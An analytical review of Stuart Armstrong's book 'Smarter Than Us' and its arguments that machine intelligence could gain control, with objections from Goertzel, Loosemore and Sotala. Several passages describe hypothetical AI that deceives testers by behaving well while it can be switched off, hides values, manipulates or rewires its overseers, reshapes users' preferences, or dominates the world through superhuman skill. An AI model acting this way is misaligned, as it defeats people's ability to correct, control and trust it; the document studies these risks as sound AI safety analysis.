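# Stuart Armstrong's "Smarter Than Us" (2014) and its case for AI risk

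## What is the book, and why does it expect machines to gain control?

Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us: The Rise of Machine Intelligence* (2014) is a short popular book about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Armstrong, a mathematician by training, was then a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed FHI, whose task, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, was to anticipate and prevent threats to human civilisation. FHI spent a good deal of its time on AI. In December 2012 it ran a two-day conference in Oxford on machines with general intelligence, and the editorial *Risks of general artificial intelligence* lists Armstrong among the fellows who helped. FHI closed in April 2024.

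The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, commissioned and published *Smarter Than Us* (2014). MIRI, which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, studies the theory behind machines more intelligent than people. It released the ebook on 17 February 2014 with a brief notice, *New eBook*. MIRI suggested a price of $2.99 but let buyers choose what to pay, including nothing, and put the whole text online. A Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy and adapt the book for non-commercial purposes, provided they credit it and pass on the same terms.

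Readers of the forum LessWrong had voted on the title. Under the announcement, *“Smarter than us” is out!* (2014), one of them asked what regulars would get from the book and was told "a collection of the usual arguments" in an easy format, plus a short story. So the book is best read as a compact statement of what people around MIRI and FHI already believed. Several commenters wanted a paper copy because they thought strangers would take it more seriously. The head of MIRI declined, ranking the question at about the twentieth most important decision of that week. A paperback followed anyway, and a bookseller's listing for *Smarter Than Us* dates it to 1 May 2014.

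The book has eleven chapters. The first two, "Terminator versus the AI" and "Strength versus Intelligence", deal with what people fear and what they ought to fear. Chapter 3 defines intelligence and discusses whether a machine could have it, and chapter 4 discusses how powerful such a machine could become. The next four chapters are about how hard it is to tell a machine what people want. Chapter 9 is about experts and the lack of them, chapter 10 is a summary, and the last chapter, "That's Where You Come In …", is an appeal to the reader.

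Armstrong states the book's thesis in one sentence, quoted in the Goodreads collection *Smarter Than Us Quotes*. He argues that human-level AIs are plausible, that they could become extremely powerful, that programming them safely requires solving many problems in ethics and mathematics, and that present expertise is "far from adequate for the task". In the same sentence, he defines "AIs" as machines of human-level intelligence, which is much narrower than today's usage. The argument about control rests on the first two claims, and the other two matter little unless the first two are true.

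### The Terminator and the laptop

*Smarter Than Us* opens with a story in which Skynet, the machine overlord of the *Terminator* films, sends a killer robot to a university computer department to destroy a rival AI. The robot shoots up the building and reaches its target, a small laptop. In text on its screen, the laptop asks the robot to spare it and offers to help Skynet. It has a camera and a microphone, and has already worked out what its attacker is. The contest is now one of wits, and the robot's guns don't help it there.

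Armstrong argues that the robot seems the scarier of the two for an evolutionary reason, which is that the Terminator resembles the lions and bears that hunted our ancestors. But humans overcame bears long ago, and he calls the robot "nothing but an armed and armored bear". He thinks people should fear an opponent that can outthink them. Bostrom had made the same point in *Superintelligence* (2009), a short reply to a question from the online magazine Edge. He attributed humanity's dominance to its brains and called brainpower "arguably" the main limit on how fast civilisation develops.

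Armstrong (2014) made this argument again that August in an essay for a general audience, *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, published in The Conversation, which gives more of the reasoning. A human brain is not much bigger than a chimpanzee's. Yet humans number several billion and have industry, while chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand and have wooden tools, and the survival of many species now depends on what humans decide to preserve. If a small difference in brains gave humans this power over other species, a machine with a larger advantage might gain similar power over people.

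The comparison is a good one, but it understates the role of tools, writing and institutions, which accumulated over a very long time. People with modern brains lived as foragers for most of the history of the species, so brains alone don't explain the difference between a city and a chimpanzee troop. Armstrong mentions the human ability to organise groups of millions, but treats it as something the brain made possible. How much credit belongs to the individual mind, and how much to accumulated tools and institutions, matters a great deal later on.

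### From intelligence to power

The argument starts from a definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed some years earlier: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition leaves out consciousness, understanding and resemblance to people, so the objection that a machine does not "really" think doesn't apply. It also assumes part of the conclusion, because an agent that is better than humans at achieving goals across a wide range of environments, including environments with humans in them, will by definition tend to get its way. The remaining question is whether anyone will build such an agent.

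One old objection is that nobody can build a machine with general intelligence, because the "no free lunch" theorem shows that no algorithm beats the average in every possible environment. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) had already answered this in *How We're Predicting AI*. The argument only requires a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, and the theorem does not rule that out.

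Armstrong does argue for the next step, from human-level to superhuman skill, and gives three reasons. The first is that once computers can do a task at all, they tend to quickly become much better at it than people. Pocket calculators easily beat people at long division, and chess matches between humans and computers stopped being interesting years before 2014. The second reason is that an AI that is pure software could copy itself, train each copy in a different field at computer speed, and link the copies into what Armstrong calls a "super committee" in his Conversation essay, like a council of Edison, Plato and Napoleon. It could make millions of copies if a problem needed them.

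The third reason is self-improvement, an argument that goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

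Computers' track record is the weakest of the three reasons for expecting machines to gain control. Arithmetic and chess are a biased sample because computers had already mastered them. The same essay says computers "now" drive our cars, but in 2014 those were test vehicles with a person ready to take over. Computers remained below reliable human performance at driving for years.

"Human level" also may not be a single point that a machine passes through. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper from the University of California, Riverside, rejects the idea that mice, people and machines can be placed on a single scale of intelligence. It argues that AI will combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, and deep insight with mistakes that few humans would make. That seems to describe recent systems accurately, but it weakens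 Armstrong's case less than one might expect, because his argument never required a machine that is superhuman at everything.

Armstrong writes that an AI with superhuman skill in any one of three areas (social ability, technological development or economic ability) would quite likely "quickly come to dominate our world in one way or another". He argues that human-level skill in a computer would soon become superhuman, so somebody would only need to program one of the three at a human level.

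The case for power rests on this step, which Armstrong mostly asserts and supports only with sketches. In these, a machine that could predict the stock market would grow rich, and one that was good at persuasion could act as a personal assistant to everyone on Earth and steer them one at a time. One that ran economies well could sell the service until everybody depended on it, and one that was good at hacking could take over most of the world's computers. Each sketch describes a way to gain a lot of power, but none shows how the machine would get from there to dominance, or what banks, governments and rival machines would do in the meantime. A machine that won every trade, for example, would run short of people willing to trade with it.

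The best objection comes from the philosopher Magnus Vinding. *When Machines Improve Machines*, an excerpt from Vinding's book on intelligence, challenges Good's self-improvement loop, but the point applies to any single skill. Vinding argues that new technology comes from a large system of tools in which the designers' cleverness is only one part, and uses the chipmaker Intel as an example. If so, making one part superhuman moves the bottleneck to another, such as the factory, the supply of materials, or an experiment that takes a year however clever the experimenter is. The foragers were limited in the same way, since they had the brains but lacked nearly everything else.

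There are two replies to Vinding's objection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human research labour would probably drive very rapid technological development, even with bottlenecks. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that even machines with roughly human abilities would be dangerous, because there could be so many of them. His argument seems stronger than the book's, because a very large population of competent workers can run the factories as well as design the chips, which a lone superhuman trader cannot. Vinding's objection still counts against the word "quickly" and the idea that one skill would be enough.

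Armstrong hedges both premises with "likely" but says "we can assume" the conclusion. If each premise independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that both were true would be 64 per cent, which is high enough to worry about but too low to assume. The conclusion also covers two very different futures, since it says the world will come to be dominated "by AIs or AI-empowered humans". For the machines to end up in charge instead of their owners, either the machines must pursue goals that nobody meant to give them, which the book's middle chapters discuss, or the owners must give up control.

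### Out of the loop

Armstrong expects the owners of AI to give up control without anyone having to seize it. He writes that people will have to leave a growing share of their decisions to the AI and will "inevitably" lose their say in all but a few important ones. If the AI decides better and faster, an institution that insists on human judgement loses to one that doesn't, and each handover is sensible on its own. Even the decisions people keep may give them little control, since the AI could predict their moves and try to manipulate whoever is nominally in charge of it.

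The mechanism is plausible, but the book gives no argument for "inevitably". Societies sometimes keep a slower human procedure on purpose, as courts do with juries. But unlike the previous step, this one does not depend on superhuman skill. It can begin as soon as software is good enough to be convenient, and reporting from Britain suggests that it has begun. The New Statesman (2026) interviewed dozens of current and former officials, advisers, technologists and MPs, and described "a quiet handing over of control" in the advice, intelligence and decision-making behind government decisions. The Bank of England uses machine learning to inform its decisions on interest rates.

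Most of those interviewees spoke anonymously, and a machine that informs a decision does not make it, since a committee can read the machine's forecast and still ignore it. The reporting supports only the early part of the drift Armstrong describes, in which people come to rely on advice they do not produce themselves. The later part, in which people would lose too much by taking the decision back, remains a prediction.

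### The absent experts

Chapter 9, "Listen to the Sound of Absent Experts", explains why asking specialists when all this will happen is unlikely to help. Armstrong had researched this problem with Kaj Sotala, then at MIRI.

Armstrong and Sotala started from what psychologists know about expertise. Experts do well on repetitive tasks with quick feedback but badly on one-off problems where feedback is late or never comes, and predicting when AI will arrive is close to the worst case. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished grind from insight. People can estimate how long a large but routine project will take, because they have seen others like it, but they cannot estimate when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Anyone who predicts a date for AI by extrapolating computer speeds assumes that only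 grind remains, and few of the people who made such predictions had shown this.

Researchers at the Singularity Institute collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. Some of the predictions were for only partial AI or for superintelligent AI, and he used those dates without adjusting them, so the numbers are rough.

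Predicted dates for AI were often fifty years apart. The main result was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Of the 62 predictions labelled expert, 21 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed were spread much like the rest. The data did not support the popular theory that predictors place AI just before their own deaths, in time to be saved by it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test this fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

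That result was a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016), Katja Grace, who ran the forecasting project AI Impacts, noted that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. She concluded that the pair had instead used a column recording how each person had reached the prediction. One of its eight possible entries was "expert authority", which appeared 62 times, matching the supposed number of experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others were therefore counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others, depending on whether they had given reasons. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction, blamed a miscommunication over how he had coded the data, and pointed out that Grace could catch the error only because the data were public.

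Armstrong then redid the comparison with the predictors sorted by profession:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups do differ, and the people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The claim that expertise makes no difference therefore has to be dropped. The wide scatter of dates never depended on the faulty column, and it is enough to support the book's important conclusion that nobody should be confident about the timing, whether they think AI is near or far. The cluster of predictions that AI was 16 to 25 years away also looks less suspicious in hindsight, because someone who said this in 2010 was naming the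 years 2026 to 2035, which no longer seems evasive.

Forecasting has changed since then. Forecasters now mostly predict scores on fixed tests a year or so ahead, which gives them the feedback that older predictors lacked. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), for instance, set an easy task at 80 per cent and a hard one at 20 per cent in each of five fields, and checked them in August. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, compared a survey's median forecasts with the results, and several were close. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

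The forecasters also underestimated scores on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks. They expected 60 per cent, and the models reached 72.6. The fifteen failed predictions in the 2012 data had erred in the other direction, by expecting AI too early. But predicting a test score a year ahead is far easier than predicting when human-level AI will arrive, so success with test scores is only weak evidence that someone can predict that date.

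The case that human-level AI is plausible is far stronger than it was in 2014. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best language models of 2019 were barely coherent, and those of early 2023 did little better than guess at science questions that need a lot of reasoning. Their successors outscore experts with doctorates. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that by August 2026 its author could delegate much of the work of scoring forecasts to two AI models, Fable and Sol. The ability is uneven, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes, and Armstrong's definition of AI requires success across a wide range of environments, so a high score in one field does not make a system an AI in his sense. But his argument about power requires only one superhuman skill, provided it is the right one.

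## Why does the book say that instructions to an AI go wrong?

A very powerful machine is dangerous only if it aims at something people would not want. The middle chapters of *Smarter Than Us* explain how that could happen even when the builders mean well and the machine follows its program perfectly. According to the publisher's description, reprinted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, AIs, like computers, "will do what we say—which is not necessarily what we ...".

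When one person asks another for a favour, most of the request goes unspoken because the listener already knows it. A computer lacks this background. If a programmer mistakenly writes a loop that stops one step too late, the computer runs the extra step. Armstrong thinks people are bad at programming because their brains evolved to understand other people. Computer science degrees take years, he writes, because students are learning "to speak to an alien mind". In ordinary software, a misunderstanding usually wastes an afternoon, since the program can't do much harm and the programmer can fix it and run it again. Armstrong worries about the same misunderstanding in a machine that can do almost anything.

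### The burning building

Armstrong uses the example of ordering an AI to fetch a person from a burning building. It goes back to a 2007 blog post, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The only help available is an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine and keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. The user can also give outcomes different chances of a reset, which makes some much more likely than others.

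The device has scanners and can match patterns, but it has no mind and doesn't understand English. So the user holds up a photo of the mother's head and shoulders, has the device select the whole body attached to them, and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. This satisfies the user's instruction, which specified only her distance from the centre of the building.

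An obvious fix is to forbid explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials scatter too widely. The mother then falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck. The user could add a rule about falls, and another against crumbling walls, because without walls she would no longer count as inside the building. Another rule would have to stop the device from waiting until the fire is out and a rescue worker carries out her body.

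The Outcome Pump also has a general safeguard, an Emergency Regret Button. The device tries to avoid any future in which the user presses this button, but that doesn't rule out futures in which the user dies without pressing it. In the story, a burning beam kills the user before they can press it.

Asking for the mother's survival, instead of her distance from the building, would be a big improvement. But it still leaves out her state of mind and her health, since she could survive with terrible burns. It also doesn't specify what else may be lost in saving her. Most people would reluctantly accept the death of the family dog but would refuse to trade another person's life for hers. Yudkowsky then asks about trading a murderer's life for hers, or the lives of two murderers.

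The user has to keep repairing the wish because they have no stored list of bad outcomes. They write a rule against an outcome only after imagining it and seeing that it is bad. To cover everything this way, the wish would need a verdict on every possible course of events, which is as hopeless as programming chess by listing a move for every position. The alternative is to write down whatever produces the verdicts. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

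That conclusion depends on how many ways the device can carry out an order. Yudkowsky's Pump can bring about anything that physics allows, provided it isn't too unlikely. A robot that could only climb a ladder and carry someone down would need far fewer rules, because it could not blow up the gas main however badly its owner phrased the order. The book's argument about instructions therefore relies on its earlier argument about power.

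Armstrong's main change is to replace the mindless device with an AI. This brings the example closer to his subject but creates a difficulty, because a machine that is intelligent in the book's sense would surely know what a rescue is. A 2016 Goodreads reviewer recalled that the book goes on to say one must define the person in terms of limbs and body parts, and called this absurd because neural networks learn such things from examples. If the reviewer remembered correctly, this is the weakest part of Armstrong's version, because it makes the problem look like one of recognising people.

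Yudkowsky addressed the same confusion in a note added to the post in May 2024. He wrote that the post is about how much has to go into a machine's goals, and that it places no limit on what a machine could understand or predict. *AI risk*, a short summary on LessWrong that makes much the same case as the book, also separates goals from understanding. An AI might understand what its programmers meant and still have no motive to act on it, because its goals are "the letter only", just as a tax lawyer can know what parliament intended and still use the loophole.

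### Spam, happiness and cancer

The same failure can occur in more ordinary tasks than a rescue. *AI risk* describes a spam filter that becomes intelligent and powerful. To reduce the number of spam messages people receive, it could have the spammers killed, shut down the internet, or kill everyone. Another AI, given the job of increasing human happiness as measured by surveys, could publicly execute anyone who reports being unhappy. If its builders measured happiness by a chemical marker in the brain instead, it could forcibly inject everyone with the chemical.

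Another reader of Armstrong, writing a few weeks after publication, mentions an AI that kills people to cure cancer. If the goal is to have no cases of cancer, a world without people meets it. Adding "and avoid bad side effects" would leave the whole problem unsolved, because sorting side effects into bad and harmless ones already requires knowing what is bad, as Arbital's *AI alignment*, an overview of the field's concepts, points out.

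These ideas were not new in 2014. One reviewer complained that chapter 7, "What, Precisely, Do We Really (Really) Want?", never mentions King Midas or *The Monkey's Paw*, the well-known horror story about wishes. Midas got the gold he wanted and could immediately see what was wrong, but Armstrong's cases add a machine that keeps searching for better ways to satisfy the wording of its instructions.

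### How fragile are human values?

The publisher's description says human values are fragile, so giving a machine most of what matters may not secure most of a good future. In some cases, it says, misdefining a single piece, such as consciousness, leaves people with roughly 0 per cent of the value they intended instead of 99 per cent. Yudkowsky had made the claim more broadly in *Value is Fragile* (2009), writing that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth".

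Whether this is true depends on how the parts of a good future combine. Suppose there are a hundred parts, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The total value could be the sum of the scores, in which case each part contributes at most one per cent of the maximum, or it could be their product.

| What the machine achieves | Value if the parts add | Value if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
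| All 100 parts at full score | 100% | 100% |
| 99 parts at full score, one at zero | 99% | 0% |
| 99 parts at full score, one at half | 99.5% | 50% |
| All 100 parts at 99% | 99% | 37% |

Consciousness is a good example because it plausibly multiplies the value of everything else. A world full of art and friendship, in which nobody experiences any of it, seems to be worth nothing. Other things we value seem closer to adding to the total. A future without chess would be poorer, but few people would call it worthless. So the qualifier "in some cases" in the publisher's description matters, and the consciousness example isn't enough to support Yudkowsky's broader sentence.

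The product is also zero only if the missing part is zero, and a part that somebody forgot to mention would not normally disappear altogether. A strong optimiser, meaning a machine that searches very hard for whatever scores highest on its goal, can make it disappear. Suppose such a machine has ten units of resources to divide between two things people value, but its builders told it about only one. It puts all ten units into that one. If the two values multiply, people get 10 × 0 = 0, when an even split would have given them 5 × 5 = 25. If they add, people get 10 either way. A sloppier machine that left one unit for the forgotten thing would have produced 9 × 1 = 9 in the multiplying case. How much people lose therefore depends on how hard the machine optimises as well as on how their values combine.

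### Would a smarter machine choose better goals?

Even a highly intelligent machine may not reject killing the patients as a way to end cancer. The usual argument for this is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which states that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be stupid will not stay clever for long. He also excludes goals too complicated for an agent to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. He argues in three steps that highly intelligent agents could have almost any of the remaining goals.

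Armstrong begins with agents that exist only in theory. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a perfect agent, maximises whatever reward signal it receives, and any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong imagines a similar agent designing a machine that could run in the real world and would serve the same goal. Anyone who thinks that no efficient machine could have a particular goal must believe that this designer would fail, and that a human society would fail too, even with a million years and huge resources.

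Armstrong next considers machines of human-level ability. Human goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and he thinks that people who could build an AI could give it any goal that some human has had. To extend this to other goals, he proposes joining two programs. One is a capable planner whose top priority is its own survival. The other is a simple monitor that checks progress towards an arbitrary goal and erases the planner if there isn't any. He compares this to holding a gun to someone's head, which changes what the person works on but not how intelligent they are.

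Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable at its last step, to superhuman machines. The main objection to this step is convergence, the idea that all superintelligent machines built by people would end up with one of a few goals, perhaps the morally correct ones. Some philosophers have given reasons to expect this. Alan Gewirth, for example, argued that consistency requires every agent to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents, and Armstrong cites a later paper that applies the argument to AI.

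Armstrong replies that if builders knew that extra intelligence would pull a machine away from their goal, they would do everything they could to prevent it, and a self-improving machine would do the same. For convergence to hold, all of these attempts must fail. His other argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about the world. If a human-level machine with any goal could ask the oracle which action would serve that goal best, the pair would act as a superintelligence with that goal. To maintain the objection, one would have to say that nobody can build such an oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

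The oracle argument is the stronger of the two. The argument about resistance assumes that builders can keep a goal in place, which is in tension with the book's claim that they will struggle to put the right one in. Armstrong replies that if builders miss their target, their mistakes should spread machines over a wider range of goals, and that there is no reason to expect those mistakes to make the goals converge. This is a good reply to the idea that machines will converge on moral truth, but a weaker one to the possibility that machines trained by people, for people, will miss by only a little. Armstrong says that the first AIs will probably come from methods aimed at a narrow range of goals, and that for their designers the thesis is mainly a warning.

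Orthogonality also doesn't show that good goals are hard to install, which is a separate claim. If the right goal were short enough, builders could simply write it down, as the reference article *Complexity of value* explains. Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, criticised earlier writing on AI risk for running together two claims, that an AI can do harm merely by not caring about things people care about, and that human values are hard to specify in some way that goes beyond the general difficulty of building AI. The burning building example is good evidence for the first claim, but it supports the second only by showing that nobody can write human values out as a list of rules. There may be other ways of getting them into a machine.

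### What the book demands of the builders

Armstrong concludes that a safe AI seems to require solving "nearly all of moral philosophy", because the builders must state the goal in code, any part they leave out could ruin the result, and philosophers still disagree about many of the parts. That conclusion follows only if the builders have to finish specifying the goal before they switch the machine on. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* lists solving all the philosophical problems in advance as only one of three options. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* adds others, including machines that users can keep correcting while people go on working on the philosophy. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* rejects "putting in values" and proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating those predictions as uncertain.

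So the demand for philosophy makes sense only if we also assume that the machine will be too powerful to correct once it is running. People can correct a spam filter, so they can build one that works without a theory of consciousness.

Armstrong also says that an AI must be "much, much more moral than us", and he himself states the assumption behind this, which is that people would be putting it in an "unprecedented position of power". Human morality is patchy, but a person with bad ideas usually lives among others who can refuse to go along. An AI that shared power with many rivals might need only ordinary decency, but the rivals would have to be really different from one another. A million copies of one AI, which Armstrong thinks a machine could easily make, would not check each other because they would all have the same faults.

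The builders must then write all this without mistakes. Armstrong says that even the best human software has about one error in every ten thousand lines, which would mean around a hundred errors in a program of a million lines. Most of those would presumably crash the machine or slow it down without changing its goal. Programmers find the errors that do change the goal by running the program and watching what it does. *AI risk* argues that watching would not help, because an AI with a dangerous goal would behave well for as long as people could switch it off. This would only happen if the machine could plan ahead and knew that people were judging it, but such a machine could deceive its testers long before it dominated anything.

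The last demand depends least on great power. Armstrong writes that the AI "will be compelled to change our preferences" to reach its goal. Suppose its goal is for people to have what they want, and someone wants a house by the sea. Building the house takes land, money and months of work. Persuading the person to be happy with a small flat might take a few conversations, and either would fully satisfy the goal as written. "Compelled" is too strong, since giving people what they want will sometimes be easier than changing their minds. But the incentive exists for any system whose score depends on what people want later and which can influence what they want, even a modest program with a single user. Builders could remove it by fixing the goal to people's preferences on the day the machine starts, but the machine would then keep acting on preferences people had since outgrown. Armstrong formulated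 this problem mathematically in his later research.

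## How did readers answer, and do their objections hold today?

Most people who rated *Smarter Than Us* liked it, though some found it thin. Its 395 Goodreads ratings average about 3.8 out of 5. One Goodreads reviewer called it "more an extended pamphlet than a book", and another wrote in 2024 that it was too short to support such bold conclusions. LessWrong regulars already knew the arguments, so they judged the book mainly by its use to others. In the thread *"Smarter than us" is out!*, one reader who didn't accept everything MIRI said planned to give the book to anyone who asked about MIRI. Another had for years wanted introductions of about 200, 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 words, and thought Armstrong had supplied the 20,000-word one.

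Later in 2014, Bostrom published a longer case for AI risk, *Superintelligence*, which soon became the standard work. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, wrote that Bostrom's book had won praise "far and wide" and may have helped to alarm Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. No major newspaper or academic journal seems to have reviewed Armstrong's book. Most of its attention came from people already interested in the future of technology, such as Nikola Danaylov, who interviewed Armstrong (2014) for a podcast.

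### Goertzel's doubt about philosophy

Goertzel, who was trying to build a machine with general intelligence, reviewed the book in H+ Magazine in February 2014, the month it came out. In *Saving the World with Analytical Philosophy*, he called it elegant and worth reading but found some of its core ideas "highly unrealistic". He strongly doubted that philosophers could save the world by making human values precise enough to build into an AI, as Armstrong seemed to believe.

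Armstrong replied in the comments that he expected four things from philosophy. It should break the problem into parts, such as keeping an AI's goals stable or limiting its impact on the world. It should solve some of those parts, at least partly, and ideally in a form that builders could add to any AI design. It should make clear which gaps remain. It should also expose the hidden assumptions in other people's solutions, so that researchers can drop the naive solutions and improve the rest.

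This is a sensible list, but it requires much less than the book does, because a person can find a flaw in someone's proposal without solving "nearly all of moral philosophy". Goertzel had doubted that formalised values would save the world. Armstrong answered that careful analysis would be useful, which Goertzel could have accepted without changing his mind. Goertzel then added a reply to the end of the review. Armstrong began his reaction on LessWrong with "Sigh" and said he had already addressed the point several times.

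Goertzel argued in 2015 that the minds people build will not be random picks from all possible minds, because people will design them, teach them and live alongside them. As an alternative to writing values down, he suggested that an AI could absorb them from these dealings. He called one version of this idea the Value Learning Thesis, which Sotala quotes in full. It concerns a machine that people consistently and thoroughly teach to uphold human values while its intelligence rises to the human level. According to the thesis, the machine will very likely end up acting on those values if it has little computing power beyond what it needs to meet its teachers' requests. Goertzel tried to work this out for his own project, OpenCog, in *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), but OpenCog was only partly built.

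The fourth item on Armstrong's list is useful here because the condition about computing power is a large assumption. A machine with spare computing power could study its teachers as well as their lessons, and work out what they like to see. The thesis also covers only AI's progress to human level, whereas Armstrong worries mostly about what happens after that.

Still, Goertzel guessed better than Armstrong how builders would proceed. The companies that make today's AI models did not wait for philosophers to formalise human values. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which the company uses in training, explains in ordinary prose how it wants its model Claude to behave and why. Writing it surely took some moral philosophy, but the document relies on a reader that can follow an explanation. That is very different from describing a good world "perfectly to a computer program",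 the standard set in the publisher's description of *Smarter Than Us*.

### Learning from examples

In February 2016, a Goodreads reviewer objected to defining a person limb by limb, comparing it to explaining addition to a computer in terms of voltages and circuits. Programmers don't do that, because lower layers of the machine handle it. Similarly, the higher layers of a neural network build complex features out of simpler ones. The reviewer also rejected the idea that builders must list every special case. Nobody gives a self-driving car a list of all the objects it must not hit, because it learns about them from data.

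The reviewer was right about concepts. Sotala had made a similar concession the year before, noting that a program trained only to judge whether English sentences are valid also learns a good deal about how the world works. He still thought human values were complex, but he no longer saw this as such a strong reason for pessimism. MIRI had also accepted the point by 2017. In a research agenda from that year, quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), MIRI observed that nobody can write a rule for recognising cats in pictures, but that people can build a system that learns to do it. MIRI hoped that machines could learn values in the same way.

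However, examples cover only a limited range of situations, and a powerful machine may go well beyond them. Yudkowsky imagined a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and an AI whose goal was to produce whatever the network counted as a smile. If the training data included no microscopic smiley faces, the network might count one as a smile, and the AI might then fill the galaxy with them. Bill Hibbard, the researcher whose proposal Yudkowsky was attacking, found this absurd because an AI clever enough to control the galaxy would be able to tell a smiley from a human face.

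Hibbard's reply works only if the machine's best judgement about faces determines its goal. In Yudkowsky's example, the small network determines the goal, and that network stays the same however much the rest of the machine learns, so the AI could recognise that a smiley is not a happy person and still make smileys.

### Would a clever machine miss the point?

Richard Loosemore developed Hibbard's complaint into a general argument. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he discusses stories by Yudkowsky, MIRI and others that closely resemble Armstrong's. In one of them, an AI that is supposed to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip against their will. Loosemore thinks the story is inconsistent because it gives a machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable a belief that would make us call a person insane.

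Loosemore blames an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". The machine in these stories reasons its way to a conclusion and then treats it as beyond question, even when its engineers protest. He argues that a machine as intelligent as its makers would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it sometimes has to stop a search early for lack of resources. It would therefore have good reasons to doubt a conclusion that horrified everybody. He adds that real AI developers put sanity checks into their systems all the time.

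In Sotala's retelling, programmers train an AI on requests that get steadily more open-ended, from stacking coloured blocks to writing a sonnet and then defending its choice of words. Each request requires some knowledge of what the programmers have in mind. An AI that could misread "make people happy" as an order for dopamine drips would have failed much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when told to stack blocks. A Goodreads reviewer of Armstrong's book made the related point in 2015 that people who hire an expensive lawyer are partly paying for advice on what they should want, so a very intelligent AI might help its owners work that out.

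The usual answer to Loosemore is that knowing what people want is different from being motivated by it. MIRI's 2017 agenda illustrates this with contraception. People know why natural selection made sex pleasant, but they use contraceptives anyway, because knowing what evolution "intended" gives them no reason to go along with it. Loosemore's machine would reconsider if it suspected an error in its reasoning. But if a machine's goal really were to maximise dopamine, the drips would not be the result of an error, and the machine would learn from the engineers' protests only that they had wanted something else.

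Loosemore does have a good reply, which is to make the machine check with its programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky had considered giving an AI a preference for keeping its programmers satisfied, and objected that it might satisfy them best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check first would rewire them before asking. I think the two were describing different machines. A rule to ask before acting forbids the rewiring, while a goal of maximizing approval encourages it. Builders can choose the rule, as Loosemore says, but reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, creates pressure towards the goal, because the system tries many things and the training strengthens whatever scores well.

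Sotala accepted Loosemore's point about literal-minded machines and defended only a weak form of the claim that human values are especially hard to instil. He argued that values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. An AI might become powerful before people had finished teaching it, or hide values it expected them to change. It might also learn values that match ours in every test and then extend them in ways that most people would reject.

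Sotala used the example of someone he had met with strong psychopathic traits to show how good behaviour can rest on a wrong understanding. Until quite late in life, this person believed that people cried on purpose to win sympathy, yet was socially successful and even charismatic. The person eventually realised that the pain was real. A superintelligent AI surely would too, but by then it might already have settled on other values. Sotala was still fairly hopeful, and thought that bright, cautious people would probably solve the problem if they took it seriously.

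### What current models do

Today's language models show that Loosemore was right about literal-mindedness, at least for ordinary requests. They fill in most of what a speaker leaves unsaid, so someone who asks a chatbot how to get a person out of a burning building doesn't have to tell it not to blow the building up. Researchers can now test the separate question of whether training makes the models care about what the speaker wants.

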